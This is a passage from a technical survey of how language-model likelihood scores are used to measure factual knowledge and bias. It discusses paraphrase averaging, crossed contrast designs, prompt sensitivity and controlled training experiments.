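Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied to Clark that experimenters do not usually pick their items at random. Schuurman (2011), summarising the consequence in slides for a university seminar, writes that careful matching or counterbalancing of the items greatly reduces the bias, and that a test that treats only the people as a sample is then good enough. Matched templates are the same precaution. They remove the form effect but do not reduce the interaction, so the number and variety of templates still limit how far a result generalises.

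### What every paraphrase of one side shares

The error discussed so far comes from the choice of wordings, and a perfect sample of wordings would remove it. The content effect is a bigger problem because it includes everything that distinguishes the two statements in every wording, not only knowledge of the fact.

"Sydney" appears in every paraphrase of the false statement, and people write about Sydney more often than about Canberra. Suppose this adds 3 points to the false statement's score each time, and the model's knowledge of the capital adds 5 points to the true statement's score. The mean difference then settles at 2, as in the worked example. If the knowledge added only 2 points, the mean difference would settle at −1, and a researcher would conclude that the model has the fact wrong, with more confidence as they added paraphrases.

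Negation behaves in the same way. In the pair "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the true statement has an extra word. It is also an odd thing to write, since people seldom deny something unless somebody has suggested it. A paraphrase can replace "not" with "isn't" or "it is false that", but every version must express the denial, which lowers its probability. How much it does so in real models is an empirical question, but averaging over wordings cannot remove the effect.

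A crossed design can remove the effect of names, which averaging cannot. It swaps the parts of two facts so that every name appears equally often in true and false statements. The scores below are invented and use the template "X is the capital of Y".

| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | −12 | −15 |
| **Rome** | −17 | −16 |

Someone who tested only the Italian fact would find that "Paris is the capital of Italy" scores higher than "Rome is the capital of Italy", −15 against −16. But in this table Paris scores 3 points more than Rome on average, whatever the country. The crossed contrast adds the two true sentences and subtracts the two false ones:

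$$C = \ell_{\text{Paris, France}} + \ell_{\text{Rome, Italy}} - \ell_{\text{Paris, Italy}} - \ell_{\text{Rome, France}} = -12 - 16 + 15 + 17 = 4$$

Anything that depends on the city alone appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does anything that depends on the country alone. The chain rule shows what is left. Each sentence's score is the log-probability of its opening ("Paris is the capital of") plus the log-probability of the country after that opening. The openings cancel, which leaves

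$$C = \log \frac{P(\text{France} \mid \text{Paris} \dots)\; P(\text{Italy} \mid \text{Rome} \dots)}{P(\text{Italy} \mid \text{Paris} \dots)\; P(\text{France} \mid \text{Rome} \dots)}$$

This is a log odds ratio, the usual measure of association in a two-by-two table. A value of 4 means that the two correct pairings are jointly about 55 times as probable as the two swapped ones. The contrast does a similar job to the PMI score but needs no separate estimate of how common each name is. A researcher can compute $C$ in each template and average over templates, which deals with the interaction as before.

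The log odds ratio has a weakness, which is that it measures association of any kind. Paris and France appear together in writing about food, elections and football, and a model that had learned only this would also give a high $C$ in every paraphrase, because each one contains both names.

Crossing other parts of the sentence can remove some of this association. For example, the true pair could be "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" and "Istanbul is the largest city in Turkey", with the cities swapped in the false pair. All four sentences contain "Turkey", so the link between city and country cancels, leaving the link between each city and its description. That link is still not quite the same as the fact. Istanbul was the Ottoman capital for centuries, so its name will have appeared beside the word "capital" many times in a model's training data, which counts against the true pair. But as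 the controls get tighter, the leftover association becomes harder to distinguish from knowledge of the fact, at least from probabilities alone.

### Messages and the choice of wording

The additive model describes scores but doesn't explain where they come from. Hu and colleagues' analysis of grammar, which sums over messages and grammaticality, starts from how people produce text, so it gives a reason to expect some of these cancellations.

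They assume that most sentences are grammatical, that errors are rare and mostly small, and that a grammatical string expresses exactly one message. Let $m^*$ be the message of a grammatical sentence $s$, let $s'$ be a version of $s$ with one error, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the small probability that a writer makes an error. Nearly all of the sum then comes from a single term:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m^*)$$

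$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m^*) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

where $A$ reflects how many different errors were possible and how common the neighbouring messages are, and is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, however improbable it is, and leaves the cost of the error.

Three predictions follow. First, the two scores in a pair should rise and fall together, because both contain $\log P(m^*)$, but less closely when the sentences differ more in meaning. Second, the difference in score should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences, again less closely for badly matched pairs. Third, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should be hard to separate by score when they are not compared in pairs, because the variation between messages can be much larger than the effect of an error.

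Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on the roughly 280,000 pairs mentioned earlier, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English and two other models for Chinese. Scores within pairs were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences grew further apart in meaning, as measured with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The test included 67,000 pairs with deliberately implausible content, so the first prediction does not depend on sensible messages. For the second, they used existing ratings of 1,883 English pairs from articles in a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, after dropping the pairs whose sentences differed most. Differences in score correlated with differences in rating in both languages. This correlation was also predicted to weaken for badly matched pairs. It did in English but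 not clearly in Chinese, where the set was small and the embedding model may have been poor. The weak separation reported earlier showed that the third prediction also held.

For paraphrase averaging, the correlation within pairs is the useful result. The variance of a difference between two scores $X$ and $Y$ with correlation $\rho$ is

$$\sigma_{X-Y}^2 = \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

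so the more closely two scores move together, the less their difference varies. In the Canberra table, the two columns of scores have standard deviations of 5.1 and 7.1 but a correlation of 0.98, and the differences have a standard deviation of only 2.35. Hu and colleagues' pairs show that this cancellation happens in real models when two sentences share nearly everything except the feature under test. Their pairs share a message and differ in grammar, though, while factual pairs share a frame and differ in message. The result carries over only if frames behave as messages do, and their data do not test that.

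Hu and colleagues' framework does not separate the frame from the message. To keep the mathematics simple, they define a message as a meaning together with a choice of wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, though they arguably describe the same event. This matters little for the study of grammar, but it means that two paraphrases of one fact have unrelated message probabilities, so they share no quantity that an average could estimate.

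Averaging needs a looser assumption. The obvious one is to split the message into a content $c$ and a form $f$, where a writer first decides what to say and then how to say it:

$$P(m) = P(c)\,P(f \mid c)$$

For grammatical sentences in $n$ matched templates, the mean difference becomes

$$\bar{D} \approx \log \frac{P(c_T)}{P(c_F)} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(f_j \mid c_T)}{P(f_j \mid c_F)}$$

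If people who write about Canberra and people who write about Sydney choose among the templates in the same proportions, the second term is zero and the mean equals the first term. That term is the relative probability that someone expresses each content, which is not the same as the probability that the content is true.

If the proportions differ, the second term may not average out even when the set contains every possible wording. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a true content and a false one, and each can be worded in only five ways. A stock phrase has 80% of the true content's probability and the other four wordings have 5% each, while the false content's wordings have 20% each. The mean log share is −2.44 for the true content and −1.61 for the false one, so averaging favours the false statement by 0.83 points. Adding up the probabilities, as log-sum-exp does, would score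 them equally. Well-known facts probably have stock phrases more often than falsehoods do, which would make the mean slightly biased against the facts that people repeat most.

### Whether paraphrases should be equally probable

A more basic objection is that if a model gives very different probabilities to two sentences with the same meaning, the probabilities do not measure meaning, and averaging them cannot help. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) come close to this position in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, which criticises a common way to compare how well models handle different languages, scoring translations of the same text. They argue that if the scores measured meaning, paraphrases within one language should also score roughly alike.

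They tested this on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators. Two were ordinary translations, and the other two reworded those as much as possible. They scored the sentences with small models trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament, using the negative log-likelihood per token, where lower means more probable. A sentence counted as consistent if all four German versions scored higher than the English one or all four scored lower. With a separate model for each language, 47% of the sentences were inconsistent, so which language scored better depended on the German version used.

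Averaged over all the sentences, the four German sets differed little, scoring between 6.43 and 6.64, all below the English 6.91. But re-sorting the versions of each sentence, so that one set always received the easiest version and another the hardest, spread the averages from 5.89 to 7.23, with English in between. German would therefore seem easier to model than English with the easiest set and harder with the hardest.

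This is a good warning about selection, but it is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. Each set contains one version of each sentence, so the averages are taken over sentences. Paraphrase averaging would take the mean of all four versions, which is below the English score however the versions are sorted. The risk lies in how the four versions were obtained. If a translator or a paraphrasing model tends to produce easy wordings for one side, it can bias the set in the same way as deliberate sorting.

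*Apples to Apples?* (2026), another study of evaluation across languages, rejects this premise, arguing that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing and carry different amounts of information. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, but "Can you play chess?" might also be about whether there is a board in the house or whether it would be rude to start a game. Even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may differ slightly in meaning. So no theory gives a reason to expect two paraphrases to be closer in probability than a sentence and its translation.

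The study also repeated the German experiment with only the two ordinary translations and with the total score of each sentence instead of the score per token. English now came out as more probable than German in every version of the test, even when the German set consisted of the more probable translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable with samples of 1 to 100 sentences and settled at about 500. *Apples to Apples?* treats the mismatches in single sentences as noise that a large sample removes. That is reasonable for 500 sentences about different things, because their errors should be close to independent. It is not reasonable for 500 paraphrases of one sentence, because the correlation between their errors limits how much error averaging can remove.

 

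Paraphrase averaging does not require paraphrases to be equally probable, and *Apples to Apples?* is right that they may not be. In the Canberra table, the most probable wording of the true statement is about 440,000 times as probable as the least probable one. This does no harm, because the Sydney sentences vary in much the same way. To keep the interaction small, the method needs a change of wording to have a similar effect on both sides of the contrast, which is plausible when the templates are matched.

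Some paraphrases change which statement is true. Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, for example, but the seat of government is The Hague. When a paraphrase replaces "capital" with "seat of government", the model's score may move by several points because the sentence now states a different fact. A researcher who averages that score with the rest will count the model's knowledge as an error.

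## Tests that reword sentences for existing models

Paraphrase averaging assumes that rewording affects both members of a contrast pair in much the same way. Researchers can check this without any training by rewording the test sentences and scoring them again with an existing model.

### A bias test that depends on single words

Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, reworded sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs for measuring social bias. The sentences in each pair differ only in the group they mention. For example, one might describe a woman as bad at saving money and the other a man. A model counts as biased on a pair if it scores the stereotypical sentence higher.

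The researchers took the first 100 pairs and reworded the phrase that carries the stereotype in three to five ways, so that "bad at saving money" became "bad at cutting expenditure" or "bad at pinching pennies". This produced 383 pairs. Both sentences in a pair got the same new phrase, so each rewording is a matched template. They then scored the pairs by pseudo-log-likelihood with five masked language models and checked whether the same sentence still scored higher.

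The original and its paraphrases often disagreed. They agreed in 75% of cases with DistilBERT, the most stable model, and in 57% with MPNet, the least stable. On gender items, agreement with ALBERT was only 38%. How bad these figures are depends on what counts as a case, which the paper leaves unclear. If each paraphrase counts separately, 57% is barely better than the 50% expected by chance. If an item counts as agreeing only when all its paraphrases match the original, chance would give 12.5% at most, so 57% is well above chance.

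One item is about a man who attacked a girl on her way home, and the two sentences differ in the man's race. With "attacked", ALBERT scored the sentence about a black man higher by 0.018, and with "assaulted" by 0.061. With "ambushed", it scored the sentence about a white man higher by 0.134. The mean of the three differences is −0.019, which reverses the original result, but its standard error is 0.059, so the average shows no clear preference either way. (The paper reports similar reversals for BERT and RoBERTa, but the figures for those two models match to within 0.0001, which looks like a copying error.)

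Many of these items may be best judged as showing no clear preference. Most of the differences lay between −0.25 and 0.25, and Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya suggest treating such pairs as about equally likely. A small interaction between the wording and the group is enough to change the sign of a difference that close to zero.

The reason "ambushed" behaves differently is less clear. Perhaps the training text linked the word to one group more than the other, or the word may add meaning, since people plan an ambush but not every assault. The scores would look the same in both cases. Without an independent record of how biased ALBERT is, the experiment also cannot show whether the mean of the three differences is closer to the truth than the original difference.

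### Changing the words and changing the syntax

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, separately measured the effects of changing a sentence's vocabulary and changing its structure. Their main set has 391 items, most of which contrast a plausible event with an implausible one made by swapping the participants, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Every sentence also has a passive version, and 249 of the items have a partner with different words and nearly the same meaning, such as "The instructor purchased the computer".

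They scored the sentences with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and the 30-billion-parameter MPT, the largest of the five. They also had 658 people rate the sentences' plausibility from 1 to 7, with about 23 ratings per sentence. When swapping the participants made the event impossible, the models scored the plausible sentence higher in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both participants were people or animals, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models scored the plausible sentence higher in 74% to 84% of pairs, and the average human rating was higher for the plausible sentence in 95%.

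The table shows how closely the scores of related sentences matched.

| Sentences compared | Correlation of model scores | Correlation of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Active and passive versions | .79 (GPT-2 and GPT-J) to .93 (BERT) | .96 |
| Versions with synonymous words | .27 (BERT) to .56 (MPT and RoBERTa) | .90 |
| Plausible and implausible versions with the same words | .57 (RoBERTa) to .95 (BERT) | −.29 for impossible events, −.17 for unlikely ones |

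Synonyms changed the scores far more than the passive voice did. Even with a correlation of .56, the scores of one version account for only 31% of the variance in the other, compared with at least 62% for active and passive. The synonyms are imperfect, since a computer need not be a laptop, but people rated both versions almost alike, so changes in plausibility explain little of the weaker correlation. Larger models do not seem to help, because RoBERTa did as well as the much larger MPT.

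Averaging therefore has to deal with more than "spurious syntactic correlation." In these models, the choice of nouns and verbs was a larger source of variation than the sentence frame, and a researcher who varied only the frames would miss it.

The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Swapping the teacher and the laptop reverses the meaning but keeps the words, and the models' scores for the two versions were still positively correlated. BERT had the highest correlations when the words stayed the same and the lowest when they changed. Kauf and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the scores and found effects of word frequency, sentence length and, for some language models, voice. None of these had a main effect on the human ratings.

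However, these correlations use whole scores, while a contrast pair uses the difference between two scores. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so much of the synonym effect could cancel. The models ordered passive pairs about as accurately as active ones, which is direct evidence of stability for the passive voice. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya's reversals show that some pairs change order when the vocabulary changes, but the correlation of .56 is not enough to work out how many.

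Some errors would probably remain however the sentences were reworded. Only one of the five models scored "The craftsman taught the trainee" above "The trainee taught the craftsman", though people found the choice easy. Kauf and colleagues suggest that such failures are partly due to reporting bias, in which likely events are underrepresented in text because people write more readily about unusual ones. If so, the average score over paraphrases would have the same bias as the score of a single sentence.

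### How much of the error comes from wording

When a model gets a question wrong, it may lack the knowledge or have trouble with the phrasing. Ordinary test accuracy cannot separate these causes, because each question appears in only one form. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much phrasing contributes to such errors.

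Let $\theta$ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. Paraphrastic consistency, $P_C$, is the probability that the model gets two paraphrases of the same problem either both right or both wrong:

$$P_C = E\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right] = 1 - 2E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The quantity $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance of correctness within one problem. If $A$ is the accuracy over all paraphrases of all problems, the total variance of correctness is $A(1-A)$, so the share that comes from paraphrasing is

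$$\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)} = \frac{1-P_C}{2A(1-A)}$$

If a model with 80% accuracy gets every paraphrase right on four of five problems and every paraphrase wrong on the other, $P_C$ is 1 and paraphrasing explains none of the variance. If it instead gets four out of five paraphrases right on every problem, $P_C$ is 0.68 and paraphrasing explains all of the variance.

To estimate these quantities, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. In one type of problem, the model has to decide whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. In one example, a man stands in front of a cashier, the conclusion is that he is smiling, and the new sentence is "The man got a discount". The researchers accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase because it plays the same role in the problem, although it adds a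 detail and would fail a test requiring each sentence to imply the other.

RoBERTa, trained on these tasks, was the most accurate model, with a consistency of about 0.9. Because an accurate model's correctness varies little, paraphrasing can account for a large share of that variance even when consistency is high. On the three data sets for the task above, the published accuracies and consistencies imply a share of roughly 35% to 49%.

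Models may be inconsistent because they rely on cues that crowdworkers accidentally left in the problems and that rewording removes. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa on the new sentence without the situation or the conclusion. Where this model got the original problem right, a cue was probably present. On the other problems, the full model's consistency was 84.0%, 86.5% and 93.5% on the three data sets, compared with 91.4%, 87.4% and 90.9% where a cue was likely. Because the full model was inconsistent in both groups, such cues cannot be the whole explanation, though the test detects only cues that reveal the answer from one sentence.

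They also repeated the main test with 7,295 machine-written paraphrases. In three of their four data sets, RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human-written ones, which differed more from the originals in both words and structure. A researcher who averages over machine-written paraphrases may therefore see less variation than other wordings would produce. Such paraphrases also tend to share errors.

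The measure $P_C$ has no direct equivalent for likelihoods. Srikanth and colleagues chose to score answers as right or wrong because low confidence can come from trouble with the language or with the reasoning. As a result, a rewording that shrinks the margin between two answers without changing their order does not affect $P_C$. High consistency also does not mean that a model is right, since a model that gets every paraphrase wrong has a consistency of 1.

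### Prompts and scoring rules

Later studies of wording mostly vary the prompt around a question and leave the question itself unchanged. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, released 250 million model predictions on prompts varied in this way. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice data sets and combined 13 phrasings of the instructions with 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 option orders, and prompts with and without solved examples. This gave 6,552 prompts per question. They ran five models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

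OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This range is weak evidence about paraphrasing because the prompts also varied the order of the answer options. One order always put the correct answer first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and could score close to 0% with another. The instructions' phrasing alone had an effect of 8 percentage points for Mistral, averaged over all the other settings. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

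Habba and colleagues also found that Mistral did unusually well with the original prompts of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. In 35 of the exam's 57 subjects, its accuracy with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its mean over all prompts. Averaging over prompts would therefore lower Mistral's reported accuracy. The average would be a better estimate of its performance with an arbitrary prompt, but not necessarily of its knowledge. A question that a model gets wrong in every version is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a single wrong answer, and the data set contains such questions.

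Much of this apparent sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the four open models by the log-likelihood of the options. They also had all the models write an answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether it matched the correct one.

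On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 0.17, which must be a slip, perhaps for 0.017, since twelve values that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, although on GPQA, a harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Simple rules for matching written answers also caused instability, but on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the rules recognise equivalent expressions, they gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

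These results are a problem for paraphrase averaging, which relies on log-likelihoods. With some templates, Gemma-2's accuracy by log-likelihood was 25%, no better than guessing among four options, but with the judge it averaged about 90% on the same questions. The log-likelihoods from those templates reflected almost none of what the model could do, perhaps because the scored strings did not match the way it would have begun its answer. The mean accuracy over all 12 templates has to be lower than the accuracy with the best one, so if the judged answers are the standard, the mean is further from the model's true accuracy.

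This evidence is inconclusive because Hua and colleagues averaged accuracies over templates. Paraphrase averaging instead combines the scores for each question before choosing an answer, which could work better or worse. Scoring plain statements also avoids instructions and answer labels, which probably cause some of the trouble.

Even with better scoring, single answers remained less stable than overall accuracy. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. On GPQA, the figure was only 52%. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same despite these changes, because a template that turns some right answers into wrong ones also turns some wrong answers into right ones. The changes offset each other only across many questions, so they still matter to a researcher who wants to know about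 one particular fact.

### Scores that come from the answer options

In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) changed the answer options instead of the wording around them. In HellaSwag questions, they replaced one wrong ending with "Hello, everyone." Under log-likelihood scoring, Llama 3.1 8B chose the greeting 93% of the time. The phrase is short and common, so it has a high probability after almost any text.

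Dividing by length stopped this trick but not one that used longer text. When the replacement was a three-sentence welcome speech full of stock phrases, length-normalised scoring chose it in 41% of ARC-Challenge questions.

To measure the problem in ordinary questions, Cho and colleagues scored each option twice, once with the question and once with an empty string in its place. They called a decision choice-sensitive if most of the gap between the two highest-scoring options was already there without the question. About 50% to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the model scored each option as a continuation of the question, compared with about 20% to 40% when the prompt also listed the options.

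Their remedy, the normalised probability shift by the question (NPSQ), starts from the PMI score and divides it by the option's negative log-probability without the question. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, leaving out any list of options in the prompt,

$$\text{NPSQ}(a; q) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)}{-\log P(a)}$$

The result is the fraction of the answer's improbability that the question removes. The table applies it to three options with invented log-probabilities.

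| Option | Without question | With question | PMI score | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | −20 | −12 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Long wrong answer | −40 | −30 | 10 | 0.25 |
| "Hello, everyone." | −8 | −9 | −1 | −0.13 |

The greeting gets the highest log-likelihood, the long answer the highest PMI score and the correct answer the highest NPSQ. The division can also mislead, since a common wrong answer that went from −4 to −2 would get an NPSQ of 0.50 and rank above all three answers.

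In the experiments with greetings, NPSQ chose the false option in fewer than 0.17% of questions. It was less reliable when the prompt listed the options and one of them told the model to ignore the others. With Llama on MMLU, NPSQ chose that option 10% of the time, compared with 27% for log-likelihood scoring.

Cho and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but averaging over them should do little to reduce this kind of error. "Hi, everybody" and "Good morning, all" are also common phrases, so a greeting would keep its advantage in most wordings, just as "Sydney" keeps its advantage over "Canberra" in every template. A researcher would have to correct for this advantage separately, with NPSQ, the PMI score or a crossed design.

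### Answers that survive rewording

Rewording sometimes changes very little. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. The researchers asked 12 recent models whether such sentences made sense, using 200 different statements. To check whether the models had merely memorised the famous form, the researchers wrote three paraphrases of each sentence and two versions with extra material between the halves.

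None of the four model families accepted the changed sentences more often than the original. But among individual models, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning accepted "but I don't think it is" more often than the original ending. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models may have read it as "I think it isn't", in which case the paraphrase had changed the meaning.

They also tried the reverse, keeping the sentence and changing the situation. If a pupil reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that", the combination no longer sounds odd, because the pupil never asserted the first half. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 points with reasoning and 40 without, far more than for an ordinary sentence in the same setting. This check is a useful addition to any paraphrase test, because a score that never changed would pass a test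 that only reworded sentences.

The study used yes-or-no answers to prompts, so it is not evidence about sentence likelihoods, which can disagree with a model's answers. It also shows that stable answers reveal little about why they are stable. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have recognised a well-known philosophical example despite the new wording and applied the textbook rule without working out what the speaker believed.

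## Experiments that control what the models were trained on

Researchers usually don't know exactly what text an existing model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a fact missing from that text or from the wording of the question. Researchers who train a model themselves choose which facts and phrasings go into the training text. If they change one thing and keep the rest the same, any systematic difference in the scores comes from that change.

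Comparing models or data sets that happen to differ is a poor substitute for controlling the training data. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on strings from random automata, simple machines that move between states and write a symbol at each step. They tested how well a model learns one part of an automaton when that part appears more or less often in the training data. They first counted how often the part happened to appear, then forced the count to a chosen value. The two methods gave different answers in all three settings, and in one the trend reversed, because automata that rarely use a part also differ in other ways. Facts in ordinary text probably have the same problem, since an obscure fact appears rarely, in few wordings and with rare names.

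*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted facts into the training of OLMo-7B and tracked the average log-probability of the answers in a set of test sentences. The average jumped as soon as the model trained on a batch containing the facts, and fell again while the facts were absent. It rose most for sentences that tested memorisation and less for those that tested whether the meaning had carried over to new wording. Average log-likelihood therefore responds when a model learns something, but a rise alone does not show that the true statement has become more likely than a false one.

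### Sentence patterns tied to a topic

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created spurious syntactic correlations. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to this question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning. The model may be responding to the pattern, or it may produce "France" whenever "Paris" appears.

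To separate these explanations, they took pairs such as Paris and France from a Wikipedia-based data set and gave each relation, such as country or genre, its own template. The template for country was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples, then had the models complete sentences that used either the relation's own template or one from another topic. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models.

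| Wording of the template | 1B, own / other | 7B, own / other | 13B, own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words with the same tags | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

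With the exact training wording, using a template from another topic lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Their accuracy on nonsense was never above 0.27, so the pattern alone was not enough to produce the answer, and the Paris example is not typical of the controlled test.

The drop is also less surprising than it looks, because the templates are deliberately vague. "A fundamental association" could refer to any relation, so after this training the template is the main sign of whether the model should name a country or a genre. Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", a model continued with "province" instead of "Spain". This counted as an error, but "province" is a sensible answer because the template came from a relation about what kind of thing something is. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pick the relation from the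 sentence pattern, but not that the pattern would outweigh a clear phrase such as "is located in". The antonyms are a weak test too, because one of them, "to lack a superficial detachment with", is a double negative that arguably still asserts a connection.

Synonyms kept the sentence pattern, and the accuracy gap between a relation's own template and other templates stayed at about 50 points. Paraphrases with a new structure reduced the gap to 9, 12 and 34 points, partly by lowering accuracy with the relation's own template. If a correlation is attached to sentence structure, averaging over paraphrases that only swap words will preserve it. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues found that synonyms changed scores more than the passive voice did, so a good set of paraphrases needs to vary both words and structure.

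Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not trained. On a tweet-sentiment task, they used synonyms to reword instruction templates from FlanV2, a public training set. They counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. Between in-domain and cross-domain templates, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, but stayed at 0.33 for Llama-4-Maverick. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data, and the researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. Sorting the templates this way also makes a drop likely for any model that is sensitive to wording, because the cross-domain templates had already failed before they were reworded.

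### Learning a fact without learning to produce it

Shaib and colleagues taught the facts and the patterns together. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated them in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training in two stages. Most of their experiments used the small model Pythia-410M and invented countries. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while another saw them in five forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies got the same training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

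Both copies learned the new capitals, giving the right answer after "The capital of X is" 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. After "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the statement-only copy gave the right answer 0.0% of the time and the other copy 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the statement-only copy. But when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the statement prompt, it answered correctly 96.3% of the time, so it had learned the facts but the prompt's wording had kept it from producing them.

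The last few words of the prompt mattered most. In a related run on five kinds of fact, changing the end of the list prompt from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.002 to 0.814. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt did not change which forms worked.

This is a problem for any average over wordings. Over the eight forms that Jang and colleagues tested, the two copies' mean accuracies were 0.48 and 0.76, although they had learned the facts about equally well. Their accuracies in their best forms differed by only 0.003. The best wording is therefore a better test here than the average of whether a model has the fact at all. However, these figures are accuracies of generated answers, not mean log-likelihoods. A contrast pair requires only that the right capital score higher than one particular false capital, which it could do without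 being the model's top answer.

### The same text in two languages

The ParaEval paper, which proposes scoring each answer option by its most probable paraphrase, includes a controlled experiment. Janeiro and colleagues trained English and Spanish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the English models on DCLM-EDU, a collection of web text, and the Spanish models on a translation of the same documents by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. If both versions contain the same information, a difference in test scores must come from something other than knowledge.

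Each language also had its own tokeniser, with about 5.0 characters per token in English and 5.1 in Spanish. A standard Llama tokeniser has 4.9 characters per token in English but only 3.6 to 3.8 in Spanish, French or Portuguese, so Spanish answers would have more tokens and tend to score lower regardless of what the model knew. To test the effect of wording without changing the language, the researchers trained another 1B model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back.

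Claude Opus 4.6 generated five paraphrases of each answer option, giving each option up to six wordings, including the original. The table shows the English model's lead in percentage points, first with standard scoring and then with ParaEval. The 1B figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.82 → −0.16 | 1.30 → 0.30 | 1.60 → 0.50 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.30 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
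| ARC-Challenge | 1.14 → 0.03 | 1.88 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.50 |
| MMLU | 2.68 → 0.49 | 3.80 → 0.52 | 3.40 → 0.40 |

The back-translated model trailed the ordinary English model by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, it trailed by 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and led by 1.3 on HellaSwag. Wording alone can therefore produce gaps as large as those between the languages.

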